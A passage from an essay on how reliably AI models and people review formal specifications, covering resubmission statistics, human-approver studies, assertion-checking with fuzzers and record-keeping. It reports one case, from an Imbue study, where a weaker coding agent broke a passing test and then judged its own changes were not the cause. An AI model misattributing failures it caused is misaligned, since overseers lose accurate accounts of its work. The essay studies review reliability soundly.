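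More fundamentally, people can measure a critic's catch rate only on omissions that are already known. Before Kocher's discovery, nobody would have included timing leaks in such a test, so a critic that caught 80% of the known omissions might still have missed every one involving timing.

### Revising until the critic approves

The calculation changes if authors can resubmit. Suppose that whenever the critic reports an omission, the author rewords the specification without repairing it, and the critic has an independent 20% chance of missing the fault each time. After three submissions, the critic has approved about 98 of the 200 flawed specifications and nearly all the good ones, so 11% of approved specifications are flawed. After ten submissions, 18% are flawed. With more submissions, the share approaches 20%, the same as without a critic.

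A sound proof checker will never accept a false theorem, no matter how many times someone submits a proof.

Most authors will try to repair the faults. If they properly repair half of the reported omissions and only reword the others, the critic eventually approves all 1,000 specifications, of which about 67 (6.7%) are still flawed. Revision is worth doing, since the company ends up with 933 good specifications instead of 720, but the final approvals are somewhat less reliable than those from a single review. A last check by an independent critic whose comments the authors haven't seen would reduce the flawed share to about 1.6%.

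Revision may also damage correct work. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an agent that correctly repaired how a web browser reads colors. The reviewer asked only for more tests. A weaker agent added them, but it also rewrote the rounding and broke a test that had passed. It noticed the failure and decided that its changes hadn't caused it.

Imbue then had a reviewer examine 15 correct repairs. The reviewer raised issues with eight of them, but in six cases it asked only for more tests. One repair got worse when an agent responded. The sample is small, and the average score over the larger set of tasks didn't change significantly. The reviewer's comments were mostly reasonable, so the harm came from how the weaker agent acted on them. Letting the agent skip fixes it wasn't confident about prevented the worst failures.

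An author who responds to criticism of a specification can similarly make it too strict. If a critic asks what a payment service should do with negative amounts, the author might require every amount to be at least one euro. This prevents theft through negative transfers, but it also forbids a transfer of 50 cents.

### People as approvers

People also make mistakes when they approve specifications. In 2023, Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann gave 62 people rules for a simulated game of capture the flag, written in a logic for describing behavior over time, and asked them whether the rules would keep a player safe and let it complete its task. On average, participants got 45% right. They did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones because they tended to approve, and they were about equally confident whether right or wrong. Those who already knew formal methods were especially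 prone to overconfidence.

A 2024 follow-up by Isabelle Hurley, Siu and others tested whether active practice would help. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither practice nor practice with feedback made a significant difference. The exercises were short and many of the participants weren't specialists, so we can't infer from the results how well DeepMind's experts did. But a reviewer who tends to approve is more likely to miss omissions. If she catches half of the omissions in the company's specifications and flags 10% of the good ones, 12% of the specifications she approves are flawed.

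Reviewers with more expertise also miss faults, as the audit of *Formal Conjectures* showed. Such errors make it harder to measure how well models review, because researchers usually score models against human judgments. In *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025), for example, one human expert evaluated each formalization in a sample chosen because the human-written versions were likely to contain errors. *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026) used a language model to match Lean statements with passages in an online mathematics text. The model wasn't accurate enough to work without human checks. But of 16 reported exact matches that at first appeared wrong, 14 proved correct on closer inspection.

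Only the user can decide what she wants, as Lahiri argued, so a model can warn her but can't overrule her. This is one advantage people have over a model that doesn't depend on accuracy.

### The question a proof checker can't address

When Schmalz (2012) asked on a mailing list how trustworthy proof tools were, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, replied that he had never seen work spoilt by a prover bug but had seen plenty spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties". The prover bugs of 2026 weaken his first point, at least for proofs built to exploit them. The case reports on verified systems support his second.

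A language model can flag a property as irrelevant, which a proof checker can't do. For example, it may flag that the one-clause sorting specification allows a program to drop numbers from its input, or that leftpad's users want columns that line up. Because models are trained on text about so many kinds of software, their reviews may include concerns the author has never heard of.

When a specification omits the property that matters, judgment may be the only check available. A model can judge whether a user would object to an agent's proposed action, such as uploading a file of passwords. If a permitted address is public, a fallible answer to that question is more useful than a proof that the agent wrote only to permitted addresses.

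Neither kind of assurance should therefore replace the other. If a specification has a 5% chance of missing something serious, running a sixth proof checker will help its users very little, while another hour spent reviewing the specification may help them a lot. A team that calls both results "verified" misleads readers, who will assume that the specification is as certain as the proof.

### Who should do what, and what to record

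A team can give each step to whoever does it best and record enough for others to question the result:

| Step | Who does it | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the purpose | The user | Examples of acceptable and unacceptable behavior, in ordinary language |
| Write the specification | An engineer or a model | The exact text, the assumptions and the definitions it uses |
| Search for faults | Models, testing tools and people | Every counterexample, the cases considered, the critics used and the number of drafts they saw |
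| Accept the specification | A responsible person | Her name, her reasons and any objections left open |
| Write the proof | Anyone or any model | The proof itself |
| Check the proof | At least two independent checkers | Their versions, the axioms allowed and the results |

The person who accepts the specification should form her own view before seeing the models' verdicts, since an approval may make her less likely to look for omissions. When critics find nothing, the record should read "no fault found" and list what they looked for. If the list for the payment service includes negative and very large amounts but not transfers from an account to itself, a reader can notice the gap.

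Asking critics narrower questions also helps. The audit in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) requires a model to decide whether the Lean statement implies the textbook's, and whether the textbook's implies the Lean one, before scoring. For the one-clause sorting specification, the correct answers are no and yes, respectively. If a model answers yes to both, someone can refute the first answer with the routine that returns an empty list. A score without those answers would be much harder to dispute.

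It is even better if the reasons for an approval can be tested. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore that reviews code for security. When its agent judges a piece of code secure, it must write the conditions that judgment depends on into the program as assertions. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that violate them.

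A function in the color-management library Little CMS seems to guarantee that two counts of a picture's color channels agree, so a model that reads the code may well approve it. But the function makes an exception for a wildcard setting, and a malicious file can use this to set one count to 13 when the other is 1. If "the two counts are equal" is written as an assertion, a fuzzer can search for an input that violates it. A system in which an agent writes such assertions and a fuzzer tests them found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. However, if the agent misunderstands what the code is for, its assertions will contain the same misunderstanding, and it can't write an assertion about a danger it hasn't considered.

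The record must link each approval to a particular version of the text, a problem that *ProofPatch* also addresses. Suppose a reviewer approves the two-clause sorting specification, and a programmer later changes the definition of "ordered" so that each element must be strictly smaller than the next. The line stating the theorem stays the same, but it no longer means what she approved. Running the proof checker again rechecks the proof but not her approval, so the project should mark the approval as out of date as soon as any definition it depends on changes.
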